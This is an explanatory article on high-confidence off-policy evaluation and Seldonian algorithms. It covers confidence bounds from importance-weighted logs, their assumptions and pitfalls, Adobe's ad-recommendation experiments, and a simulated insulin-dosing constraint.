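# What high-confidence off-policy guarantees promise to the people who deploy them

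## What a confidence bound on an untried policy says

High-confidence off-policy evaluation is a group of statistical methods for judging a decision rule that nobody has used yet. The methods use records of decisions made under an older rule to calculate a confidence bound on the new rule's performance. For example, they might give 0.26 as a 95% confidence lower bound on the share of visitors who would click under a new rule for choosing advertisements. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) set out the problem under this name for sequences of decisions in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*. A learning algorithm can work out a new rule from old records and return it only if the lower bound on its performance exceeds a baseline, usually the performance of the rule already in use.

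The terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose actions from experience of their rewards. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, a website's policy might show each visitor ad A with probability 0.9 and ad B with probability 0.1. A trajectory is a sequence of actions and what followed them, such as the ads shown to one user over several visits and the resulting clicks, or one patient's doses and measurements during a hospital stay. Each action earns a reward, which in the ad example is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The return of a trajectory is the total of its rewards, sometimes with later rewards counting for less. The behavior policy made the decisions in the records, and the evaluation policy is the candidate whose average return we want to know.

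The obvious way to find out how well an untried policy performs is to run it, as companies do in A/B tests, which split users at random between the current system and a modified one. Li, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines*, describe the drawbacks for a commercial search engine. A test may last weeks and takes substantial engineering work, a poor variant reaches real users, and the volume of queries limits how many tests can run in a month. A single log, by contrast, can be used to evaluate any number of candidate policies. Trial and error is even harder to defend for medical decisions, and Thomas and colleagues list patient diagnosis and the automatic dosing of an anesthetic among the applications that such concerns hold back.

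### Reweighting the old records

A log shows what happened after the action that the behavior policy took, and nothing about the alternatives. If a visitor saw ad A and left, nobody knows what ad B would have done. Importance weighting works around this by counting a record more heavily when the new policy would take the recorded action more often than the old one did. For a single decision, with old(a|s) and new(a|s) for the probabilities of action a in situation s under the two policies, the importance weight is

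w = new(a|s) / old(a|s).

Multiplying each recorded reward by its weight and averaging gives an estimate of the new policy's performance. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over possible data sets, and the reason takes two lines. Write r(s, a) for the average reward of action a in situation s. Since the old policy chose the actions, the average weighted reward in that situation is

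Σₐ old(a|s) × [new(a|s) / old(a|s)] × r(s, a) = Σₐ new(a|s) × r(s, a),

and the right-hand side is what the new policy would earn.

For a trajectory of several decisions, the weight is the product of the weights for each decision, and it multiplies the whole return. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the probabilities with which users or patients react and new situations arise. The reaction and situation probabilities are the same under both policies, so they again cancel in the ratio. The method is very convenient because the analyst needs no model of how people behave.

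A website shows ad A with probability 0.9 and ad B with probability 0.1. Visitors click on A 20% of the time and on B 30% of the time, so the current rule earns a baseline of 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.21 clicks per visitor. A candidate rule always shows B, so its true click rate is 0.30, but nobody at the company knows this. Every record of A gets weight 0 / 0.9 = 0 and every record of B gets weight 1 / 0.1 = 10. The average weighted reward is 0.1 × 10 × 0.30 = 0.30, which matches the candidate's true click rate.

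An estimator that is right on average can still be far off when it has little data. Thomas's dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), used 500,000 trajectories from a policy that moved at random to evaluate another policy for a small simulated maze. The mean of the weighted returns was 0.900, which matched the true value to three decimals. Yet about 70% of the individual weighted returns were almost zero, and the largest was 68, although the return itself cannot exceed 1. An estimate from only a handful of those trajectories would usually have been far too low, and occasionally far too high.

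### From an estimate to a lower bound

A lower confidence bound subtracts a margin for this kind of luck. The simplest margin comes from an inequality of Wassily Hoeffding's from 1963. In the form that MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives, it concerns the sum S of n independent random quantities, each of which lies in a known range. If every range has width b, then

P(S − E[S] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t² / (n b²)),

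where E[S] is the expected value of the sum. Now set the right-hand side equal to δ, the failure rate that the user is willing to allow, solve for t and divide by n. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true performance ≥ average weighted return − b × √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

In the example a weighted reward lies between 0 and 10, so b = 10. Let δ = 0.05 and suppose that the estimate equals the true value of 0.30. With 10,000 records the margin is 10 × √(3.00 / 20,000), or about 0.12, which puts the lower bound at about 0.18. This is below the baseline of 0.21, so a cautious algorithm keeps the current rule, although the new one would bring over 40% more clicks. The bound reaches the baseline at about 18,500 records. With 100,000 records the margin is about 0.04 and the bound is about 0.26, so the algorithm can return the new rule.

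Showing B to everyone and counting clicks would have settled the matter with about 185 visitors. The factor of 100 between the two sample sizes is the square of the largest weight. Nine in ten records in the log are of no use for evaluating the candidate, because they show an ad that it would never choose. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2021) uses a standard measure of this loss, the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights after the weights have been scaled to add up to 1. For 10,000 records of which 1,000 show ad B, the effective sample size is 1,000.

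Weights can grow much larger over sequences of decisions, because the weights from each step are multiplied together. If each trajectory had consisted of five visits, the largest weight would have been 10⁵. On a standard simulated task, driving an underpowered car up a hill in at most 20 steps, Thomas and colleagues found that weighted returns could in principle exceed a billion. With 100,000 trajectories, Hoeffding's formula gave a lower bound of −5,831,000 on a return defined to lie between 0 and 1. This bound is true but worthless, so they derived a sharper one that does not depend on the largest possible weight.

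The derivation requires that the candidate policy be chosen without using the records that enter the bound. An algorithm that tries a thousand candidates on the same records and keeps the one with the highest bound will tend to pick a candidate whose bound is high partly by chance, so the 95% confidence level no longer applies. Algorithms designed to provide this kind of guarantee therefore set part of the data aside for a final safety test.

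### What the 95% refers to

Suppose the website collected its 100,000 records many times under identical conditions and computed the bound from each data set. The candidate's true click rate would stay the same while the bound varied. The 95% confidence level means only that the bound would be no higher than the true rate in at least 95% of those data sets. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* distinguishes the procedure, which is random and has a 95% success rate, from the particular interval it produced, which is fixed. Once the company has a bound of 0.26, the candidate's click rate is either at least 0.26 or it is not.

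Thomas gives the example of an executive who asks a researcher for a 95% confidence lower bound on a new policy's performance. The computation returns 0.8. The researcher may report that 0.8 is a 95% confidence lower bound, but not that performance will be at least 0.8 with probability 0.95. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, explains that the second claim also requires a prior distribution over how good the policy might be. The mistake is common enough that *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, found versions of it in the model answers of studies meant to test people's understanding.

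Suppose a team tests 100 candidates, each on fresh data, and every one is slightly worse than the current policy. At δ = 0.05, up to five of them will pass on average. Every policy the team then deploys is worse than the one it replaced, even though the guarantee has held. The allowed failure rate limits how often a bad candidate passes, which is the property that defines Seldonian algorithms when the user chooses the constraint. The share of passing policies that are bad also depends on how good the candidates were to begin with, and the bound contains no information about that.

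The bound applies to an average over the whole population that produced the log, not to any single visitor. Suppose one visitor in ten never clicks on B but clicks on A as often as everybody else, while the other nine click on B a third of the time. B's overall rate is still 0.30 and the bound is the same, but switching from A to B leaves a tenth of the visitors worse off. This hardly matters with ads, but it might matter a great deal with drug doses.

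### What the bound takes for granted

The 95% also holds only if the assumptions behind the calculation hold. For an off-policy bound there are seven.

1. The logged probabilities are correct: each is the probability with which the behavior policy really chose the recorded action.
2. There is overlap, so that the behavior policy sometimes took every action the evaluation policy would take in the same situation; where overlap fails, the expected estimate can only fall, provided that returns are never negative.
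3. The trajectories are independent of one another.
4. The process that produces situations and rewards is stationary, which means that it does not change between the collection of the data and the use of the new policy.
5. There are no hidden confounders, that is, no unrecorded factors that influenced both the action and its outcome.
6. The records are correct, so that the situations, actions and rewards in them are those that occurred.
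7. The reward measures what the deployer cares about.

Some of these assumptions are familiar from other fields. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), for example, calls overlap "positivity" and the absence of hidden confounders "sequential exchangeability."

Logged probabilities are the easiest to test. Suppose the website's software showed ad B with probability 0.12, but the log records 0.10. The weights are still 10, so the estimate for the candidate becomes 0.12 × 10 × 0.30 = 0.36 instead of 0.30. Li and colleagues warn that small errors do the most damage where the logged probability is close to zero, because the calculation divides by it. They compare how often an action appears in the log with how often the logged probabilities predict it. Here, 12,000 showings of B in 100,000 records, against an expected 10,000, would reveal the error. Another check is whether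 the importance weights average 1, as they should for any candidate. Here they would average 1.2. Both checks would miss the error if the true probability was 0.08 for half of the visitors and 0.12 for the other half, since the overall count and the average weight would match their expected values. The estimate would still be wrong if the two halves respond differently to B.

An average weight far from 1 may point to a faulty log, missing overlap or simply too little data. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) computed the average on more than 103 million ad displays from the advertising company Criteo. For banners with one product, it stayed close to 1, even for a candidate policy that chose products uniformly at random (0.982). For banners with three or more products and candidates far from the logging policy, it was clearly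 below 1, and the 99% confidence intervals did not include 1. The most likely reason is that the sample contained none of the few records whose enormous weights would have raised the average to 1.

When the behavior policy is a known program, the analyst can easily check overlap by comparing the two policies' probabilities in the recorded situations. If there is a gap, whether the lower bound still holds depends on whether returns can be negative. Suppose the candidate shows B half the time and a new ad C, which the old rule never used, the other half. The records hold no information on C's rewards, and *DOLCE* (2025), a paper on off-policy evaluation, points out that in such cases no reweighting can supply it. The estimate converges to 0.15, which is B's contribution alone. Since C cannot earn less than zero clicks, the true average is at least 0.15 and the lower bound still holds. Thomas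 and colleagues prove this for trajectories in general. If complaints counted as −1, C could pull the true average below 0.15 without changing the estimate. Rescaling all returns so that the worst possible one equals 0 restores the guarantee, because every untried action then counts as a worst case. Thomas shows that the guarantee is also lost in variants of the estimate that divide by the sum of the weights. In this example, such a variant would return 0.30 however badly C performed.

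An analyst can partly check independence and stationarity. To check independence, the analyst can look for users who appear in the log many times under different identifiers. In the extreme case where each visitor left ten identical records, 100,000 records carry only as much information as 10,000, and the valid bound is 0.18 rather than the 0.26 the formula gives. To check stationarity, the analyst can compare the early part of the log with the late part, though this can't prove that conditions will stay the same. Thomas gives the example of bacteria that become resistant to a drug after data collection ends, so the old records make the drug look better than it now is. He adds that any method that learns from the past must make some assumption of this kind.

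Data generally offer no way to test for hidden confounders. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) construct a case with one binary action and an unrecorded factor that affects both the action and the reward. Weighting the records gives the action an average reward of 0, but its true average would be 0.4 if it were imposed on everyone. More data would tighten the bound around the wrong number. Here the estimate is too low, which is the safe direction for a lower bound, but it can also be too high. In their medical example, doctors prescribe a new drug mostly to patients with access to better care, which makes the drug look more effective than it is. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) explains that ruling this out requires a record of everything relevant that the clinicians used in deciding.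 On a website, by contrast, the condition holds by design if the software picks each ad using only recorded information and its own random numbers. Bareinboim and colleagues prove this result for any system that sets the actions itself.

Checking whether the records are correct requires an audit against an outside source, such as a payment system that shows which purchases took place. No statistical check can show whether the reward was well chosen. If a website uses clicks as the reward, the bound applies only to clicks. If ad B attracts people who click but never buy, the company loses money even though the bound of 0.26 is valid.

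## Choosing web advertisements: the first lower bounds and improvement guarantees

Adobe sells software that decides which advertisement or offer each visitor to a company's website sees. Most such software treats every visit as if it came from a new person, and shows the ad most likely to get an immediate click. Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh illustrate what this can miss in *Personalized Ad Recommendation Systems for Life-Time Value Optimization with Guarantees*. Under one policy, half of the visitors click on their first visit and nobody comes back, so there are 0.5 clicks both per visit and per visitor. Under another, four visitors keep returning and make 17 visits and 6 clicks in total, which is only 0.35 clicks per visit but 1.5 per visitor.

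Reinforcement learning can maximize clicks per visitor, but its policies need checking before they are used on real visitors. In 2015 the same three researchers published a lower bound on a policy's performance over whole sequences of visits, and then an algorithm that searches for a policy that passes a test based on such a bound.

### Why long sequences produce enormous weights

In the hill-driving task, Thomas and colleagues used a mediocre driving policy as the behavior policy and adjusted its parameters toward better performance to get the evaluation policy. No action was more than about three times as likely under the new policy as under the old one, but over 20 steps, factors of just under 3 can multiply to about 2.5 billion. In 100,000 simulated trajectories, the largest weighted return was only about 316, and the average was 0.191.

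Hoeffding's margin is proportional to b/√n, where b is the largest possible weighted return, hence the useless lower bound of −5,831,000. An inequality that Maurer and Pontil published in 2009 does better because it uses the variation in the data, and b appears only in a term that shrinks with n instead of √n. For 100,000 trajectories and δ = 0.05 that term is

7b × ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) ≈ 130,000,

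so the resulting bound, −129,703, is no more useful. (Both results correspond to a b of about 1.5 billion, somewhat less than the 10^9.4 that the paper gives.)

### Cutting off the upper tail

The solution is to cap every weighted return X at a chosen threshold c, which gives Y = min(X, c). With c = 100, a weighted return of 316 counts as 100. Since Y is never larger than X, the expected value of Y cannot exceed the true performance of the new policy. Any valid lower bound on the expected value of Y is therefore also a valid lower bound on the true performance. The estimate is no longer unbiased, but the bias can only make the bound more cautious.

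Theorem 1 of the evaluation paper turns this idea into a formula. It allows a separate threshold for each trajectory, but the authors use a single one in practice, and the theorem then reads as follows. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true performance ≥ Ȳ − s × √( 2 ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7c × ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

where Ȳ is the average of the truncated returns and s is their standard deviation.

- Ȳ is the estimate itself. It falls if c is so low that truncation removes much of the total.
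- The term with s is a margin for the variation in the sample. It shrinks with √n.
- The term with c is a margin for large values that the sample may happen to represent badly. It is Maurer and Pontil's term with c in place of b, and it shrinks with n.

The proof divides each Y by c to get numbers between 0 and 1, applies Maurer and Pontil's inequality to them, and multiplies the result by c, which gives the formula. The weighted returns must never be negative, so all returns are first rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The proof makes no assumption about how heavy the upper tail of the weighted returns is.

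In the hill-driving task, the best threshold was around 100. The term with c is then only about 0.009, compared with 130,000 when b was used. A much lower threshold would reduce the average, and a much higher one would make the term large again. The theorem requires a c that does not depend on the data used to compute the bound, so the user can't try many thresholds on all the data and keep the one with the highest bound. Thomas and colleagues therefore used a twentieth of the trajectories to choose c and the rest to compute the bound. They call this method ad hoc, but a bad choice of c only loosens the bound.

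They compared four bounds on the same 100,000 trajectories.

| Method | What its margin depends on | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | largest possible weighted return, divided by √n | −5,831,000 |
| Maurer and Pontil | variation in the sample, and largest possible weighted return divided by n | −129,703 |
| Anderson | the whole distribution of the sample | 0.055 |
| Truncated bound (Theorem 1) | variation in the truncated sample, and threshold divided by n | 0.154 |

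Anderson's 1969 bound doesn't depend on the largest possible value. With this much data, it amounts to setting the 430 or so largest weighted returns to zero and averaging the rest. The average falls from 0.191 to 0.055, so less than half a percent of the trajectories supplied about 70% of the estimate. Anderson's bound also requires all the data to come from one behavior policy, whereas the truncated bound allows data from several policies, which the logs of commercial websites often contain.

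### Two million simulated visitors

For the advertising test, Thomas and colleagues used data from the website of a Fortune 50 company to build a simulator of its visitors. The simulator describes each user by 31 numbers. At each of 20 visits, the policy chooses between two classes of ads, the simulated user clicks or does not, and the numbers change accordingly. The current policy got about 0.0765 clicks per user, roughly one click for every 260 ads. A policy from one of Adobe's learning algorithms got about 0.086, or 12% more.

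After 2 million trajectories from the current policy, the truncated bound for the new one reached 0.077, just above the baseline, while Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22, even with 20 million. The authors note that such a small guaranteed gain might not repay the cost of switching, so they generated another 3 million trajectories, which raised the truncated bound to 0.0803. They then "deployed" the new policy for a million users and added those records to the rest, which raised the bound again, apparently to 0.081 (the published caption has 0.81, which must be a misprint).

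This deployment also took place in the simulator, so no visitor to the company's website saw an ad that the new policy chose. In a simulator, anyone can run both policies to measure their true performance and see how tight the bound is. But the simulator also satisfies nearly all the assumptions by construction. Its users are independent and never change their habits, its logged probabilities are exact, and no unrecorded factor influences both ads and clicks. The test therefore shows how much data the bound needs, but not whether the guarantee would have held on the real site.

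Two million users is about a week of traffic for a site with 300,000 visitors a day. A real log of 20-visit histories would take longer to collect, since people come back over weeks or months. Thomas points out in the dissertation that nobody can tell when such a history is complete, because a user may return after any length of time. The simulator also gives every user the same number of visits whatever ads they see, so it leaves out the effect that motivated the work, that good ads bring people back.

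The dissertation repeats the test with another company's data and needs far fewer records. With 100,000 trajectories of ten visits each, the 95% lower bound for the new policy was 0.00447 clicks per visit. Its true value was 0.00496, and the current policy's was 0.00432. The reduction in records probably comes partly from the shorter sequences and partly from better weighting. A click on the second visit can't depend on ads shown later, so Thomas weights it only by the decisions up to that point. This keeps the estimate unbiased and removes factors that would only add noise.

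### Finding a candidate without spoiling the test

A bound is useful only if there is a policy to apply it to. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) let the algorithm search for that policy. The user specifies the baseline and the allowed failure rate δ. The constraint is always on performance, though later algorithms also let the user constrain other quantities.

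Returning whichever policy has the highest bound on the full data would break the guarantee. If there are two candidates and both are worse than the baseline, each has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the failure rate can be as high as 10%. This is the multiple comparisons problem, and Thomas reports that the method made far too many errors in preliminary experiments.

A possible remedy is to divide the allowed failure rate among the candidates. With 100 candidates, each test would run at δ = 0.0005. The factor ln(2/δ) in the truncated bound would rise from 3.7 to 8.3, so each test would need a little over twice as much data. This may be acceptable for a short list, but it doesn't suit a search over a continuous range of policies, where the number of candidates has no natural limit. Thomas and colleagues chose to test only one policy.

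1. The algorithm puts a fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the other four fifths in a test set.
2. For each policy in the search, it uses the training set to estimate performance and to predict the lower bound that the test set would give. If the predicted bound reaches the baseline, the policy's score is its estimated performance. Otherwise the score is the predicted bound. The policy with the highest score becomes the candidate.
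3. The algorithm computes the candidate's lower bound from the test set. If this reaches the baseline, it returns the candidate, and if not, it returns No Solution Found.

The third step is the safety test. The search does not use the test set, so it can examine any number of policies, or even be badly designed, without raising the failure rate above δ. The search only affects how often the algorithm returns something useful.

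In practice the search is the hard part. With few trajectories it tends to find a policy that looks excellent on the training set by chance and then fails the safety test. To reduce this, the authors restrict the search to mixtures of the current policy and a new one,

mixture(a|s) = α × new(a|s) + (1 − α) × current(a|s),

where α lies between 0 and 1. On the website that shows ad B to a tenth of its visitors, α = 0.5 would keep the candidate from showing B to more than 55% of them. A small α prevents wild candidates but also excludes the best policies. The algorithm chooses α by cross-validation, which means that it repeatedly searches on one part of the training set and checks the result on another.

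The guarantee does not require the algorithm to find an improvement. A program that always answered No Solution Found would satisfy it, so Thomas dropped the name "high confidence policy improvement" in the dissertation. An older method, conservative policy iteration, does guarantee that, with high probability, it will change a policy that is far from optimal and that the change will be an improvement. But it needs much more data. On a small maze, it required more trajectories to make a single change than the new algorithm needed to come close to the best policy.

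### Exact and approximate bounds

The truncated bound involves no approximation, and for this it pays in data. Thomas and colleagues also tried two approximate bounds. One uses Student's t-test, which treats the average of the weighted returns as normally distributed. For a large sample and δ = 0.05 the bound is

average − 1.645 × s / √n,

where s is the standard deviation of the weighted returns. The corresponding factor in the truncated bound is 2.72, and the term with c comes on top of it. Even where that term is negligible, the truncated bound needs about 2.7 times as many trajectories to get the same margin. The normal approximation becomes accurate as n grows, but with a heavy upper tail this can take a very large n.

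The other approximate bound uses the bootstrap. The computer draws 2,000 new samples from the data with replacement, calculates the average of each, and finds the value that about 5% of these averages fall below, after correcting for bias and skewness. This doesn't require a normal distribution, but it treats the sample as if it were the population. An algorithm that uses either approximation was called "semi-safe" at the time, and later papers call it quasi-Seldonian.

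They tested all three methods on random numbers from a skewed distribution with a known mean, using samples of 20 to 2,000 numbers and repeating the experiment 100,000 times. The truncated bound never exceeded the true mean. The t-test bound exceeded it in fewer than 5% of cases for small samples, and the rate approached 5% as the samples grew. The bootstrap's error rate stayed close to 5% at all sample sizes, but was slightly above 5% in a longer version of the experiment in the dissertation. For a user who chooses the bootstrap, δ is therefore a target that the true error rate may slightly exceed.

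In the hill-driving task, the algorithm with the truncated bound found improvements with 900 trajectories, or with 400 when it searched only mixtures. The t-test needed less data, and the bootstrap needed the least. When the algorithm ran repeatedly, collecting new data between runs, the bootstrap version found improvements after as few as 50 trajectories.

Over repeated runs, the algorithm wrongly approved a policy less than 0.6% of the time in the hill-driving task, and never in the maze or the advertising simulator, whichever bound it used. These rates are below the allowed 5%, but they are weak evidence that the approximate bounds are valid. The algorithm can only make an error if the search proposes a bad candidate, and the search is designed to avoid that. The advertising result also comes from just ten trials. If the error rate per trial were 5%, ten trials would pass without an error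 60% of the time.

A further approximation can do more harm. To reduce variance, Thomas combined the bootstrap with an estimate that divides by the sum of the weights. With a single trajectory, the weight cancels and leaves the plain return, which reflects the old policy. With a few trajectories, the estimate still partly reflects the old policy's performance. In simulations where the new policy was worse than the old one, the resulting bound was too high much more often than 5% of the time. Thomas argues that this does little damage when the baseline is the current policy's performance, because the bound still rarely exceeds that level. The argument fails if the deployer sets the baseline lower. For example, a company might accept somewhat fewer clicks in return for cheaper ads, and could then use this bound to approve a policy that falls below even the reduced baseline.

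### Running the algorithm every month

A website keeps producing data, so its owner will want to run the algorithm repeatedly. Daedalus, a procedure for doing this, keeps a list of approved policies. It runs the one with the best predicted performance, divides the new trajectories between the training and test sets, and searches for another candidate. When a policy joins the list, Daedalus empties the test set and starts refilling it. In the hill-driving task, this worked better than a single run on the same number of trajectories. With 200 trajectories and either approximate bound, repeated runs reached an average return between 0.7 and 0.86, compared with about 0.6 for one run. Repeated runs help because better policies generate data about situations that even better policies would encounter, which tightens the bounds.

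The guarantee, however, covers each run separately, so over k runs the limit on the probability of approving at least one bad policy is kδ. The improvement paper mistakenly gave it as 2δ, or 10% at δ = 0.05, for any number of runs. Thomas (2017) corrected this in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* after a reader, Dohyun P. Kim, pointed out the mistake. The dissertation already had the right formula. At δ = 0.05, twelve monthly runs allow a probability of up to 60% that at least one bad policy is approved during the year, and after twenty runs the limit reaches 100% and guarantees nothing.

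The 60% is only an upper limit. If the twelve runs were independent, the limit would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, but they share training data, and Thomas leaves open whether the lower figure applies. The real rate is likely to be much lower with the truncated bound, which rarely errs, and with a search that proposes few bad candidates. A deployer who wants a 95% guarantee for the whole year can set δ to 0.05/12 in each run. The factor ln(2/δ) then rises from 3.7 to 6.2, so each safety test needs about two thirds more data. This is a modest increase, but the deployer must choose δ before the first run, and must know roughly how many runs there will be.

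In the experiments, the baseline for the repeated guarantee stayed fixed at an estimate of the *original* policy's performance. Suppose the website starts at 0.21 clicks per visitor and reaches 0.30 after a few runs. A later change that took it back to 0.22 would be a serious loss but would not count as a failure. The user may raise the baseline after each improvement, but later policies then need more evidence to pass. Because the baseline is itself an estimate, the stated δ also does not cover the chance that the old policy was better than estimated.

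Thomas and colleagues recommend a variant, Daedalus2, that never empties the test set. Each safety test can then use all earlier test data, which matters a great deal because the truncated bound needs so much data. But this makes the candidate policy depend on the data used to test it, which the split was meant to prevent. January's test data determine whether the policy changes, and so which policy runs in February. The algorithm uses the training data from that policy to pick its next candidate, then tests the candidate using January's test data again. The proof therefore covers Daedalus2 only until the first policy change.

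The authors expect the effect to be small, because most of the influence passes through a single yes-or-no result and they think the caution built into the truncated bound far outweighs it. This is plausible, but they do not calculate how large the effect could be, and the bootstrap has no such caution to offset it. All the experiments with repeated runs used Daedalus2, so their low error rates are for a procedure without a complete proof.

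### Real logs from two banks

In the follow-up on ad recommendation, Theocharous and colleagues applied the three bounds to logs from two banks' websites. The first bank's campaign had seven offers and about 200,000 visits, and the second's had twelve offers and 4 million visits. The banks' software had assigned some people, on their first visit, to a group that saw randomly chosen offers for the rest of the campaign. These people accounted for about 20,000 visits at the first bank and 250,000 at the second. The researchers trained their policies on the other visits and computed the bounds from the random group's visits.

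This design satisfies two assumptions. The logged probabilities are known exactly, and every offer had the same chance of appearing, so any policy overlaps with the logged data. The weights also stay small. The new policies showed the offer with the highest predicted value 90% of the time, so with seven offers the largest weight for a single visit is 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. Only about 5% of visits were return visits, so the weight for most trajectories had a single factor. The simulated users, with 20 visits each, posed a much harder statistical problem than the banks' real customers.

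As expected, the policy trained for immediate clicks had the best bounds for clicks per visit, and the policy trained for long-term value had the best bounds for clicks per visitor. The published plots compare both policies with a random choice of offers, but not with the targeting strategy the banks were already using, which is the baseline a bank would care about.

The authors also suggest using the bounds to pick the best of several policies and to choose which facts about visitors the algorithm should use. Their learning procedure correctly makes these comparisons on a validation set and keeps a separate test set for the final bound, but a team can easily undo this by looking at the test set too early. *Ad Recommendation Systems for Life-Time Value Optimization* (Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) reports that, in the first bank's data, the learned policies did no better than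 random until the researchers discarded most of the facts about visitors. A team that tried one selection after another until the bound on the test set looked good would face the multiple comparisons problem again, even though it had formally kept its data separate.

Drift is another concern with real logs. Thomas, Theocharous and colleagues found in *Predictive Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Nonstationary Decision Problems* that orders per visit at one Adobe customer had changed significantly over three years.

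There is little evidence of live use. Thomas wrote in 2015 that researchers at Adobe were using plots of the lower bound at every confidence level to judge new policies, and were working to transfer the technique to the product team. In *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020) still described systems that plan over a user's successive visits as in their infancy in industry. Their account of the two bank campaigns repeats the 2015 results and adds no live test. No published work appears to compare one of these bounds with the clicks the policy later received from real visitors.

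## Insulin dosing in a simulator: Seldonian algorithms

The advertising algorithms had only one constraint, which was that the average return they were trying to maximize must not fall below the baseline. In medicine, the goal and the harm to avoid are often different. People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin before meals because their blood sugar would otherwise rise too high, which harms their health in the long term. Too much insulin causes low blood sugar, or hypoglycemia, which can lead to confusion, coma or death. A doctor might therefore want an algorithm that improves blood sugar overall without making hypoglycemia worse.

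In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues extended the advertising work to constraints of this kind. They named the resulting algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The framework also applies to problems that don't involve policies. They used it to predict the grades of 43,303 Brazilian students while limiting the difference between the average errors for men and women. Their reinforcement learning example is insulin dosing for a simulated patient.

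### A constraint on the algorithm

Most learning algorithms search a set of possible solutions for the one that maximizes some objective. A user who wants to prevent a particular harm can add a penalty for it to the objective, or remove the harmful solutions from the set. The right size for a penalty is hard to guess, and removing the harmful solutions requires knowing which ones they are. Thomas and colleagues instead place the constraint on the algorithm:

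Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

- D is the whole data set, for example 60 days of one patient's records.
- a is the algorithm, so a(D) is the policy that it returns when given D.
- g measures the harm, and a value above 0 means that the policy is unacceptable. In the insulin example, g is the average amount of low blood sugar under the new policy minus the average amount under the current one.
- δ is the allowed failure rate.

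The only random quantity in this formula is D, the patient's records. A given policy either increases low blood sugar or it doesn't, so g has a fixed but unknown value for that policy. The records, however, could have contained other meals and readings, and the algorithm might then have returned another policy. If δ = 0.05 and we could collect the records many times, at most about 5% of the data sets would lead the algorithm to return a harmful policy.

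The statement is easy to misread when the harm is itself a probability, because it then involves two probabilities. In an example from the paper's supplement, the user considers a tumor classifier unacceptable if it labels a malignant tumor benign with a probability above 0.1%. With δ = 0.05, at least 95% of possible training sets must produce an acceptable classifier, so the remaining 5% refers to training sets, not tumors.

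The supplement also explains why two simpler formulations were rejected. One would require that the chosen policy θ belong to the set S of safe policies with high probability, Pr(θ ∈ S) ≥ 1 − δ. But θ is fixed, so this probability is either 0 or 1. The requirement then amounts to choosing a policy from S, whose contents are unknown.

The other would let the algorithm choose any policy that the data give it at least 95% confidence in. This fails because of the multiple comparisons problem. With 27 candidates, the limit on the failure rate would be 27 × 5%, or 135%, which rules out nothing. The adopted constraint applies to the policy the algorithm returns, so the algorithm's designer has to account for the search.

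Thomas and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the user to the designer. A doctor only has to recognize harm in a record, for example by writing a formula that scores a day's blood sugar readings, and doesn't need to know which dosing policies lead to bad scores. The designer has to make sure the constraint holds for any score the doctor might write. Each constraint gets its own δ, so if the doctor sets two constraints with δ = 0.05 each, the chance of violating at least one can be as high as 10%.

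The authors acknowledge that the framework doesn't protect against harms the user never thought of, so the user still has to anticipate them. The user also has to check that a particular clinic logged its probabilities correctly and that its patients haven't changed, because the designer of a general-purpose algorithm can't.

### When the algorithm returns nothing

When the data can't support any change, a Seldonian algorithm may return No Solution Found, which the framework counts as safe. This makes sense when there is a current policy to fall back on. "Safe" then means no worse than the current treatment, which might itself be poor. The authors say the framework may not be usable in applications where some new decision has to be made.

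When a Seldonian algorithm returns No Solution Found, it does not give a reason. The user may have asked for something impossible, such as two fairness conditions that contradict each other, or may have too little data. The paper lists telling these cases apart as an open problem.

A bound that satisfies the constraint exactly, like Hoeffding's, can require an impractical amount of data. A quasi-Seldonian algorithm uses an approximation, such as Student's t-test or the bootstrap, so its failure rate should be close to or below δ but may exceed it. Thomas and colleagues point out that medical researchers rely on the same approximations. They ask designers to state these approximations openly, rather than call an algorithm Seldonian by declaring that it applies only to normally distributed data when real data are only roughly normal. Their insulin algorithm uses the t-test, so it is quasi-Seldonian.

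### One simulated patient

The experiment concerns a bolus calculator, a program that tells a person how much insulin to inject before a meal. It uses the formula

injection = (blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrates in the meal / CR,

where the target is 108 milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL) and CR and CF are two settings that differ from person to person. A lower CR means more insulin. If blood sugar is on target and the meal contains 85 grams of carbohydrate, CR = 10 gives 8.5 units and CR = 8.5 gives 10 units.

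The patient was "adult#003" in a simulator of human metabolism that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials in preclinical tests. Each trajectory is one day with three meals of random size at random times, and it records blood sugar every minute. The return for the day is the average over all minutes of a penalty,

−(blood sugar − 108)² / 1623 below the target, and −(blood sugar − 108)² / 3246 above it,

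so a low reading costs twice as much as a high reading at the same distance from the target. The safety constraint uses only the part below the target. The new policy must not increase the average of this penalty, which the authors call the prevalence of low blood sugar.

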